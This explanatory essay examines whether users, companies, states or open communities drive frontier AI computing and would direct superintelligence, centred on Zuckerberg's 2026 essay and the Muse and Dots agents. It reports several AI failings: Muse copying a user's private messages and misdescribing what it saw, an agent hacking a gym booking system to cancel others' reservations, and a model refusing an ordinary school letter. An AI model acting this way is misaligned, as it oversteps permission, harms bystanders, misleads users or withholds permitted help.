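# Who drives frontier computing, and whether superintelligence would answer to users, companies or states

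## The question and the terms it uses

Frontier computing is the most powerful computing of its day. In 2026 that means the data centres where a few companies train and run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. People disagree about who drives it, and about whom it would serve if it led to machines far more capable than any person. Two events of 2026 suggest opposite answers. In an essay of 10 August, *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised every person a superintelligent agent that would work day and night on that person's own goals. Two months earlier, on 12 June, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the AI company Anthropic. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it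 was switching both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

### Two questions and four powers

Arguments on this subject often confuse the question of who brings powerful computing into existence with the question of whose wishes the resulting systems would follow.

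Sometimes the party that causes a machine to be built also directs it. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) mentions a $94 million supercomputer that the US government had ordered for work on its nuclear weapons, and the government also decided what it would compute. By contrast, demand for air travel leads airlines to buy aeroplanes, but passengers don't choose the routes. So "consumers drive computing" implies "superintelligence would serve consumers" only if the people whose demand causes a machine to be built also get to direct it. Much of the dispute is about that premise. Budgets, contracts and sales figures are evidence of who causes machines to be built, but the evidence about who would direct superintelligence is indirect because it does not exist yet. That evidence comes from how today's systems take instructions and who can overrule whom.

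"Driving" needs splitting too, because the word covers at least four powers, and different people can hold them.

Paying is the plainest way to drive frontier computing. Customers pay for a service they already use, advertisers pay to reach those customers, and taxpayers pay through public contracts. Investors pay well in advance, based on a guess about what customers will want. That guess matters a lot in frontier computing because a data centre needs so much money before it earns any. Accountants call spending on lasting assets (here chips, buildings and power supply) capital expenditure. Meta's capital expenditure budget for 2026 is $145 billion, largely for data centres, according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*.

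Owners have the right to allocate computing, meaning to decide whose work runs on their machines. The largest owners are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta that have the world's biggest data centres. Frontier labs, the companies or company divisions that train the most capable AI models, may own hardly any machines. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as tenants that rent nearly all their computing from firms like Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind, Google's own lab, gets only part of Google's capacity. SpaceX also has a frontier lab, but it rents some of its machines to Anthropic and Google, two of that lab's competitors. Tenants in turn allocate the computing they rent. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between serving its users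 and research and development.

Specifying means deciding how a system behaves, including what it answers, what it refuses, and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. The maker does most of this before release, and the user does a little more with each request. Makers and users can want different behavior. For example, Fable 5 does not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic routes to another of its models. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found these safeguards too broad, but stood by them.

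Permitting is the power to allow or forbid a use. Its holder may have none of the other powers. The US government took Fable 5 away from its users by sending a letter, without having to buy, own or redesign anything. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI at first released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to partners the administration had approved. Permitting can also lead to specifying. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, he wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported. That gives officials at least some part in deciding how those models behave.

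### A free chatbot as an example

The free version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, divides all four powers among different parties. Advertisers pay part of the cost. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, and that advertising helps keep a free version open to more than a billion people a week. By 21 October, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

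OpenAI places the ads below ChatGPT's answers and says that they do not influence those answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Advertising also covers little of the company's computing bill. By Epoch AI's account, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, fifty times that advertising rate. The rest has to come from subscribers, business customers and investors, and estimates from early 2025 put the share of users who pay at only about 5%.

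Cloud companies own the chips. OpenAI specifies how the chatbot behaves, and within those limits the user asks for a recipe or a cover letter. The US government can hold back the next model, as it did for a time with GPT-5.6. The user pays nothing, owns none of the machines, specifies only small details of the chatbot's behavior and can forbid nothing. But the user can go elsewhere, as can a billion others, and advertisers are buying their attention. Whether this amounts to driving the system depends on whether one considers paying, owning, specifying or forbidding the decisive power.

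### Compute, training and weights

Compute is the amount of calculation that someone has available or has used. It depends on how many chips there are, how fast they work and how long they run. Companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into one unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100 is a chip made by Nvidia, and it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a short and coarse number format that is now common in AI work:

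H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures capacity, as horsepower does for an engine, and leaves out how long the chips run. It is also rough, because the speeds come from specification sheets and chips can perform differently in real use. Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) often has to estimate capacity from electricity and spending.

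OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has published its power capacity. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power some 1.5 million American homes. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025 (with a range of about 1.25 to 2.2 million). Power grew by a factor of nine or ten and compute by a factor of about seventeen, which implies that the newer fleet does nearly twice as much computing with the same electricity.

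The chips use that electricity mainly for training AI models and running them. A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a program adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well on a huge body of examples. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the numbers to produce an answer without changing them. Developers also run many experiments around the training runs, and these took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The distinction affects who pays, because inference grows with what users ask for, whereas somebody has to fund training and experiments before there is a product to use.

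Preference training shapes a model's conduct by adjusting it to produce answers that people, or another model standing in for them, rate more highly. It is one tool of alignment, the effort to make a system pursue intended goals, though whose intentions count is part of the dispute.

The makers of many leading models keep the weights to themselves and let customers use the models over the internet. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whether or not its maker also publishes the data and code behind it. Meta released one, Muse Glimmer, on the day of Zuckerberg's essay. Sunnetci (2026) reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* that it has 30 billion parameters and can run offline on a home computer with a single consumer graphics chip.

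Open weights change who holds the four powers. The user owns the machine the model runs on, can retrain the model to behave differently, and keeps a working copy even if the maker or a government later wants it withdrawn. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from everyone at once because customers reached it through a service the company could shut off. Someone still has to pay to train an open-weight model, and Meta paid to train Muse Glimmer.

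### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the singularity

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, general wisdom and social skills. It could be one computer or a network of many. He expressly excludes companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single person at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community. Without that exclusion, someone could call large corporations superintelligent already and settle the question of who is in charge by definition.

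The definition is demanding, and it does not specify whom such an intellect would serve. A personal agent, meaning an AI system that acts continuously on behalf of one user, can fall far short of it. Zuckerberg describes an agent at home that plans the family's weekend baking and gives feedback on workouts, tasks that are useful but well within human ability.

Much of the thinking about the consequences of superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need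 to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's forecast failed, but his argument has lasted, and so has the difficulty in its proviso. He wrote "us" as if humanity were a single party. A machine that was perfectly docile towards its maker, or towards one government, would meet the condition for only some people.

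Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the loop in Good's argument, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This research uses compute, so the loop depends on how labs allocate it. A lab that moved chips from answering users to automated research would speed up the loop and leave less compute for its users, who currently would have no vote on the decision.

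A technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine-driven progress is too fast for humans to predict or control. Forecasts by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise the term, but its uses differ over whether it requires superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge treats such intelligence as essential and argues that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, also applies the word to a gradual subjection of people to automated business and government, which could happen without superintelligence.

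### The four views

There are four main views on who drives frontier computing and whom its most capable products would serve. In his essay, Zuckerberg argues that consumer demand drives it and that individual users should direct superintelligence when it comes. Others think the main drivers are the companies that train the models and run the data centres, along with their investors. A third group expects states to take the lead, because they can fund, direct or ban development. A fourth stresses the role of open communities, made up of researchers, firms and volunteers who share models and code for anyone to build on.

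Cause and direction are separate questions, so these views can be combined. For example, someone can consistently hold that data centres exist because of consumers and that a government would end up directing whatever they produce.

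## The view that users drive computing and should direct superintelligence

The case for users makes one claim about the past, that ordinary customers pay for computing, and one about the future, that superintelligence would follow their wishes. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Mass demand pays for each generation of machines, because only a market of many millions can cover the cost of chips and data centres.
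2. A company in such a market survives only if it gives customers what they want, since they can go to a competitor.
3. People will not let an agent handle their money, health or messages if they distrust it.
4. People come to distrust an agent that works for somebody else's ends.
5. So competition pushes companies to build agents that pursue their users' goals, and it keeps pushing as the agents become superintelligent.

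The argument relies on competition rather than generosity, since a company that imposed its own values on customers would lose them to one that didn't. One objection is that airline passengers pay for aeroplanes without choosing the routes. Supporters can reply that an agent's whole job is to take instructions, so an agent that chose its own route would be a defective product.

The claim about who pays for computing rests on current budgets and on history, such as how video game players helped fund graphics chips. The other premises concern how people and markets behave. Even if all the premises are true, they show only that users would direct superintelligence, so the view needs a separate argument that users should.

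### From amplified people to an open market

In the 1993 essay where he predicted a singularity, Vinge also described a route to it called intelligence amplification. Engineers would keep improving the links between people and computers until a person and a machine together counted as superhumanly intelligent. Vinge thought this had already begun without its developers noticing. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He expected this route to be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He proposed projects including chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and decision-support programs that took guidance from their users as well as informing them.

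If superintelligence comes this way, it is almost obvious that it would serve the user, because the user is part of it. Vinge did not expect the same of machines that think on their own. He wrote that the machine Good imagined would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Today's agents take instructions from users but are separate machines, so Vinge's reason for reassurance does not apply to them.

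Vinge also thought competition would work against control. He argued that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less able, so people competing with one another would favour the unrestrained versions. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that competition shapes machines to suit their users. Vinge had hoped to conclude that amplifying human intelligence was safer, but he could not. He argued that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

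In 2005, Kurzweil argued that an open free-market system was the best way to make AI embody human values, because the technology would advance in small steps and each step would have to find buyers. He expected AI to end up inside human bodies and brains, so that it would reflect our values "because it will be us". In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) asked, "But which of us?" He answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful first, and the rest later if the first group allowed it. He pointed out that people also build and control nuclear weapons, yet nobody concludes that an open market in them would express human values. Kurzweil himself had opposed publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

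Kurzweil's best reply is that secret government programmes would drive other development underground, where dangerous uses would be more likely to prevail. That is a reason to avoid secrecy, but it does not answer Hibbard's question. If only some people can afford amplification, the market will reflect their values.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, granted that markets could align superintelligence and asked what they would align it with. In this thought experiment, technology is near its limits and governments leave markets alone. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the others. Across all firms, those earnings are:

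retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

In this equation, money paid to people, whether as wages or as payments to owners, is a cost. Competition therefore favours firms that pay less, and eventually even shareholders lose out. Consumers' choices do not prevent this, because firms also shape what people want, and AI makes them better at it. In the extreme case, people become addicted to consumption and to work while wages fall to the minimum needed to survive.

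The assumptions are strong, and they would fail under a government that taxed or regulated effectively. But the point about wants doesn't depend on them, because a company can satisfy customers perfectly after teaching them what to want. A defender of the market could answer that a personal agent would shield its user from persuasion, since software that compares prices doesn't spend time on advertisements. Whether the agent would do this depends partly on who pays for it.

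### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg first promised everyone a superintelligence of their own in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement of 30 July 2025. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a dole. The statement contained little argument, but the essay of 10 August 2026 contains much more, including a reason why users *should* be in charge.

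People hold opposed values, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. Zuckerberg concludes that perfecting one benevolent system is the wrong goal. He would spread superintelligence among as many people and businesses as possible, so that their agents check one another as competing interests do in a democracy or an economy.

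The premise doesn't fully support this conclusion. A judge cannot satisfy both sides of a lawsuit, but both may accept the court's authority. A single system could likewise follow rules that people with opposed values had agreed on. Giving people their own agents doesn't remove the conflict either. If two neighbours want opposite decisions on a building permit, their agents will argue both cases skilfully, but someone else will still have to decide. Zuckerberg's argument from the history of absolute power is stronger. If a single system had bad values or a bad owner, nothing would be left to stop it, even if everyone agreed on what makes a good life.

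He then redefines alignment to mean that an agent shares its user's goals rather than the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Most labs, he writes, use alignment to enforce a central set of values. His example is a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school, on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical.

Zuckerberg gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review each release against them. The software consultant Jeremy Daly objects, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, that Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and therefore the election of its directors. Because he can replace the board, it is a weak check on him, though perhaps better than none. Zuckerberg defends the arrangement by saying that the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over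 releases, and he urges the other labs to adopt similar structures.

The essay's case for distribution relies heavily on two thought experiments. In the first, one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins in court even when in the wrong. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone has such a lawyer, justice becomes fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. Daly replies that courts have fixed procedures and crowded dockets. Machines on both sides could file endless motions, making lawsuits more expensive without changing who wins. But judges can limit filings, and many people now face a skilled opponent with little or no help. They would gain a lot from an equal contest, even a slow one. On balance, the example supports the case for distribution where access to legal skill is concerned, provided that the courts adapt and both sides can afford similar amounts of compute.

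The cybersecurity example is weaker. One person with superintelligent hacking ability could break into almost any system, but Zuckerberg expects that if everyone had it, defenders would find and fix the flaws first. Daly objects that attackers choose the time and target, while defenders must protect everything all the time. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more compute and sometimes better models, and that superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. The dispute is about whether, until then, defenders can install fixes faster than attackers can exploit the flaws.

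Zuckerberg seems to accept that giving everyone access at the same time would be risky in that period. He proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems before release. In his safe version of "everyone has it", the government therefore gets access before the public.

### What an auction would do

Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people. Those who want more compute would pay through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says this would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to the uses people collectively find most valuable.

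An auction doesn't measure value in that sense. The most a person will bid depends on how much they would benefit and on how much they would miss the money:

highest bid in dollars = benefit from the compute ÷ benefit from one more dollar

Suppose some compute is auctioned. A tenant fighting an eviction would gain 100 units of well-being from it, and a dollar is worth one unit to her, so she will bid up to $100. A rich investor would gain only 10 units from the same compute, but a dollar is worth a hundredth of a unit to him, so he will bid up to $1,000. He wins, although she would have gained ten times as much. The auction gives more weight to the wishes of people with more money, and it would reflect what people collectively value only if a dollar mattered equally to everyone.

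Daly argues that if intelligence stays scarce enough to auction, the wealthy get more of it, and if it becomes abundant, there is nothing left to auction. Zuckerberg accepts the first case elsewhere in the essay, where he writes that compute will always be finite and that every use of it will have an opportunity cost. He relies on that scarcity to argue that people will use compute for inventions instead of automating existing jobs. But employers have far more capital to bid with than workers do, as Daly notes, and an employer may well value automation more.

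An auction still has some merit. Compute is scarce, and without prices companies would have to ration it by queue or by an official's decision. High bids also encourage companies to build more capacity, and if Meta keeps its promise, the free version gives users a minimum that no bidder can take away. How much this protects users depends on how good the free version is. Baking recipes need little compute, but a serious lawsuit or a search for a new drug may need a great deal.

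An alternative is to give people compute directly. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). If the budgets were equal, each person's wishes would start with the same weight. If people could sell their shares, richer people could buy more influence, but poorer people would at least have something to sell.

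### OpenAI's "personal AGI"

OpenAI has adopted much of the same language. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan dated 8 June 2026, lists three main goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Like Zuckerberg, Altman and Pachocki argue that spreading power widely is safer than concentrating it and that people should decide what is worth doing.

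Altman and Pachocki disagree with Zuckerberg about who should decide the large questions. They want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development, while he warns that the United States could lose its lead if American models are delayed by even a month. OpenAI's *Our principles* adds that the key decisions about AI call for democratic processes and should not be left to AI labs alone. So under OpenAI's plan, users would direct their own systems, and public institutions would set some limits for everyone. This answers the problem of the two neighbours better than Zuckerberg's essay does, though the institutions it relies on mostly do not exist yet. Personal AGI is also one of three aims in the plan, and automated research will compete with users for OpenAI's compute.

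### Muse and Dots

Both companies now sell an early form of the personal agent. Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI unveiled Dots three weeks later. Each agent has its own computer in the cloud, keeps working after its user closes the app, and asks for approval before doing anything consequential, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026). Muse has a free version and plans at $20 and $100 a month. Dots first required a $100 plan, but OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers and to users in Europe on 2 December, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

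Zuckerberg told investors in October that more than 10 million people had set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). The research firm Sensor Tower counted 10.9 million downloads, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that about a quarter of users use Muse on a given day, most commonly for shopping, and that Meta is building capacity for more than a billion people. Dots doesn't seem to have a public user count.

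These figures support the premise that user demand drives computing. Millions of people want an agent enough to connect it to their email and calendars, and their interest helps Meta justify its data centres to shareholders. The figures are weaker evidence that users should direct superintelligence, because users and companies rarely want different things when an agent books, buys or sorts email, and neither product is close to superintelligence.

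The launch also showed that what users can command depends on the supply of compute and on whether businesses they don't control cooperate with their agents. Zuckerberg calls compute the biggest constraint on taking Muse to the rest of the world, The Daily Upside reports. In September Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, citing the security of customers' accounts and Meta's failure to notify it, according to Vesti.bg's *Скандал с AI асистента на Meta*, a Bulgarian account of a WIRED investigation.

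### Does mass adoption show that alignment is solved?

Zuckerberg thinks widespread adoption of personal agents will eventually prove that someone has solved alignment, at least with respect to individuals' interests. He argues that billions of people will adopt the agents only if alignment has been solved, so if billions are using and scrutinising them, it has been. The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that people would not adopt a misaligned agent in large numbers.

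That premise confuses trust with trustworthiness. People stop using an agent when they notice that it has acted against them, so adoption is decent evidence about failures they can see, such as a wrong booking or an unwanted purchase, but poor evidence about failures they can't. Daly remarks that billions of people used Facebook and that "adoption only proves adoption." An agent may even gain users because of a fault such as flattery, which systems can learn from the ratings people give them.

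Jason Aten, a writer for Inc, reported that Meta's Muse app suggested a column based on a private text conversation, although he remembered denying it access to his messages. When he asked, Muse replied that it had seen only the notifications on his screen. Aten then found that the app had been copying his messages to Meta's servers, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. This is one user's account, and Meta maintains that Muse collects only public information and data that users choose to share. But Aten noticed only because of the column suggestion, and without it he would have remained a satisfied user.

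The best reply is that wide use brings scrutiny, as Zuckerberg's word "scrutinizing" implies. A product with millions of users attracts journalists, security researchers and rivals, who found several of Muse's problems within weeks. Meta has already fixed a flaw in the Mac version that let malicious software take control of the agent, Vesti.bg reports. A secret system inside a laboratory would not get this kind of inspection. Helping people find faults is a good argument for wide use, but it does not show that no serious faults remain.

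Agents also become harder for users to check as they improve. A user who can tell whether an agent booked the right restaurant could not tell whether a superintelligent lawyer's advice was the best available or only good enough to seem so. Adoption would therefore be weakest as evidence when the systems were most capable, which is when Zuckerberg's argument most depends on it.

Another difficulty is that an agent can affect people who never chose to use it. Researchers who extracted Muse's instructions found an hourly routine that builds a page on each person in the user's life, including people who have never used a Meta product, according to Vesti.bg. Those people can't influence Meta by taking their business elsewhere. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* reports that an Australian man asked his agent to sign him up for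 gym classes, and it hacked the reservation system and cancelled other members' bookings.

Economists call such harms to outsiders externalities. Transpolitica's *No easy solutions* points out that they can occur even when buyer, seller and user are all content. Zuckerberg could answer that the other members' agents would defend their bookings, or that hacking falls outside his legal boundaries. The second answer is more convincing, but it relies on rules that individual users don't set.

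### Can a company that lives on advertising serve its users?

Advertising brought in 97% of Meta's income in the third quarter of 2025, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Adds More Users in Q3, Projects More AI Investment*. Advertisers pay for attention, while many users want an agent to save them time. Sceptics therefore suspect that personal superintelligence is a new name for the same engagement-and-advertising business, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test*.

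Meta replies that Muse carries no advertisements. It plans to earn money from subscriptions and from a small fee that merchants pay when Muse helps someone buy, sell or save money, according to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*. This serves users' interests better than selling attention, because Meta earns when Muse completes a task and gains nothing from keeping people scrolling. Selling the agent's recommendations would also backfire, since users who suspected that Muse had picked a hotel because the hotel paid would have no reason to trust its other choices.

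Meta's interests can still conflict with its users', because the best advice is sometimes to buy nothing, or to buy from a shop that pays no fee, and Meta may then earn less or nothing. The sums could be large, since Meta makes several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its existing apps and expects Muse to make more, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Merchants will also push for paid recommendations. An advertising executive told Digiday that if agents pick a single product for each task, paying to be that product would become critical for his clients.

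Outsiders could test whether Muse steers users toward merchants that pay fees by giving it the same shopping request many times, with and without those merchants among the options, and comparing its picks. Meta has promised a mode in which even the company cannot see a user's data, which would make personal details harder to exploit. In October that mode was not yet available, according to Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios*. Daly doubts that encryption alone would protect records of what the agent does or the data it sends to other companies.

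Charging users directly doesn't remove the conflict either. A subscriber to Dots pays a fixed monthly price, so OpenAI keeps more of it when each task uses less compute. In November, Forlini reports, OpenAI began routing some tasks to models that need less compute than its best one. That may be reasonable, and it helped OpenAI lower the entry price from $100 to $20. But OpenAI chooses the model for each task, and the user may never find out which one it chose.

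Defenders of the market answer that users who get poor service can leave. Two companies with different business models already compete to supply personal agents, and others, including Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division, have also entered the market, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. But leaving gets harder once an agent has learned a user's habits and is connected to their accounts, and harder still if friends and shops use the same agent. Global News reported that Zuckerberg told investors Meta isn't charging everyone up front partly because it wants to establish a "Muse network", which he expects to become more valuable as people and businesses join. If he succeeds, users will have more reason to stay with Muse even when a rival would serve them better.

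## The view that companies and their investors are in charge

People who think companies are in charge argue that users choose only among the products companies decide to build, much as voters choose among the candidates parties nominate. A user who dislikes Muse can switch to Dots, but both agents exist because a company decided to build them. Companies make these decisions because they hold the capital, chips, data and staff that a frontier model needs, and they commit all of it before any customer sees the product.

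The modest version of this view is that firms choose what to build within the limits of what customers will buy. Some writers go much further and argue that competition for profit will select the goals of advanced AI systems, whatever founders and programmers intend.

### How scale keeps others out

The cost of training is the first barrier to newcomers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020. Labs also need data centres, and a one-gigawatt facility takes nearly $40 billion of capital. They can rent capacity instead, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that renting still favours firms that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance.

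Once a lab has trained a model, each extra query costs little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the resulting economies of scale, which a simple formula captures:

cost per customer = training cost ÷ number of customers + cost of serving one customer

A $1.5 billion training run costs $1,500 per customer for a lab with a million customers, but only $15 for a lab with 100 million. The larger lab can charge less or keep more profit. Its revenue helps pay for a bigger model, which attracts more customers.

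Each round of this loop costs more than the last. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes that frontier training runs use 2.5 times as much compute each year while the price of compute falls by 25%:

yearly growth in cost = 2.5 × 0.75 ≈ 1.9

At that rate, a run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 will cost about $18 billion in 2030. If a shortage of memory chips limits the fall in price to 10% a year, the run will cost $38 billion. A newcomer in 2030 would have to raise that money without the customers that established labs would have gained by then.

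The barrier protects new models much better than old ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that by 2026 a lab could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that large general-purpose models are becoming a commodity. Its best example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. It also argues that the big labs have little real advantage in training data, since most of the text comes from the public internet.

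If cheap copies arrive quickly enough, the loop can break because a model doesn't earn enough to pay for the next one. In the *Memory Scarcity* scenario, frontier models become something like luxury cars. A minority of customers pay for the best, open models serve everyone else, and investors who financed data centres for a mass market may not get their money back. So the argument from scale holds only if enough customers keep paying extra for the newest model. But a company that reached superintelligence first might not need to stay ahead for long if the system could quickly improve itself, as Good imagined.

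### How universities fell behind

Universities used to compete at the frontier. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far they had fallen behind. About 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004, compared with almost 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. According to MIT Sloan, Thompson's explanation was that academics were being priced out.

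In many sciences, universities do the basic research and companies apply it. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued that AI has no such division of labour. In 2017, for example, Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was an advance in basic research that companies put to use almost immediately. Firms that dominate the applied work therefore also influence which basic questions get studied, and they have less reason to study questions that won't make money.

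Companies still produce far more of the notable AI models than universities do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba produced 42 of the 95. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so the list is selective, but industry's lead is too large for that to matter much. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

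Academics still contribute many of the ideas. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models from academic institutions and 1,425 from industry. Academia may also be starting to attract more new researchers. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford's findings, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates went into academia. But publishing an idea gives a researcher no say in which model a company trains next. Outsiders often can't check how a company built its model, because developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

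### Corporations as slow AIs

Companies may have less freedom to choose than their resources suggest. Stross (2017), a science fiction writer, argued in a talk that corporations, which have existed for centuries, are "very old, very slow AIs". A corporation is artificial, the law treats it as a person, and it pursues goals. It can replace any of its human parts, including its chief executive.

Stross compared corporations with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. Corporations have different official goals, such as making cars or selling insurance, but they all need revenue to survive. AI theorists call this instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different final goals come to pursue the same intermediate one. Stross blamed it for lobbying and for the capture of regulators by the industries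 they oversee. He also granted that regulation had made cars much safer, and that real corporations have several agendas, including the wishes of whoever is running them, which would allow founders a lot of influence.

The writer Ted Chiang made a similar comparison for a different purpose in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He thought technology companies already behaved like the AI in Elon Musk's example, which picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. People inside a company can ask whether its goal is good, but in his view the market doesn't reward them for asking. He concluded that billionaires who feared superintelligence were attributing their own attitudes to a machine, and that the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon was a more serious worry than Google's DeepMind.

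The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligent machines could both pursue a goal relentlessly while ignoring most of what people value, but he denied that this made the machines less dangerous. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he argued, but nobody infers that fusion power plants will never exist. Alexander was right, and Chiang's choice between worrying about companies and worrying about machines now looks dated, since Google DeepMind is a frontier lab inside one of the companies Chiang feared.

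Still, a resemblance between companies and machines can't show that a company's superintelligence would inherit the company's goal of earning revenue. Some process would have to transfer that goal to the machine.

### Profit as a selection pressure

Pueyo describes such a process in the thought experiment about firms that keep more of their earnings. In it, programmers have solved the technical side of alignment and can give an AI any goal they like. Some firms tell their AIs to maximise growth, while others tell theirs to be generous to workers or customers. The growth-seeking firms displace the others until most of the AIs running the economy pursue growth, although nobody chose that goal for the economy as a whole.

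Pueyo applies the same reasoning to managers and owners. Firms would replace senior managers with machines that make better decisions, and firms that paid dividends would lose ground to firms with no real owners. Pueyo compares human owners to parasites on a host that has more information and control than they do. Parasites in nature survive by breeding quickly, which shareholders cannot do. If this argument is right, no one, including investors, would be in charge of superintelligence for long.

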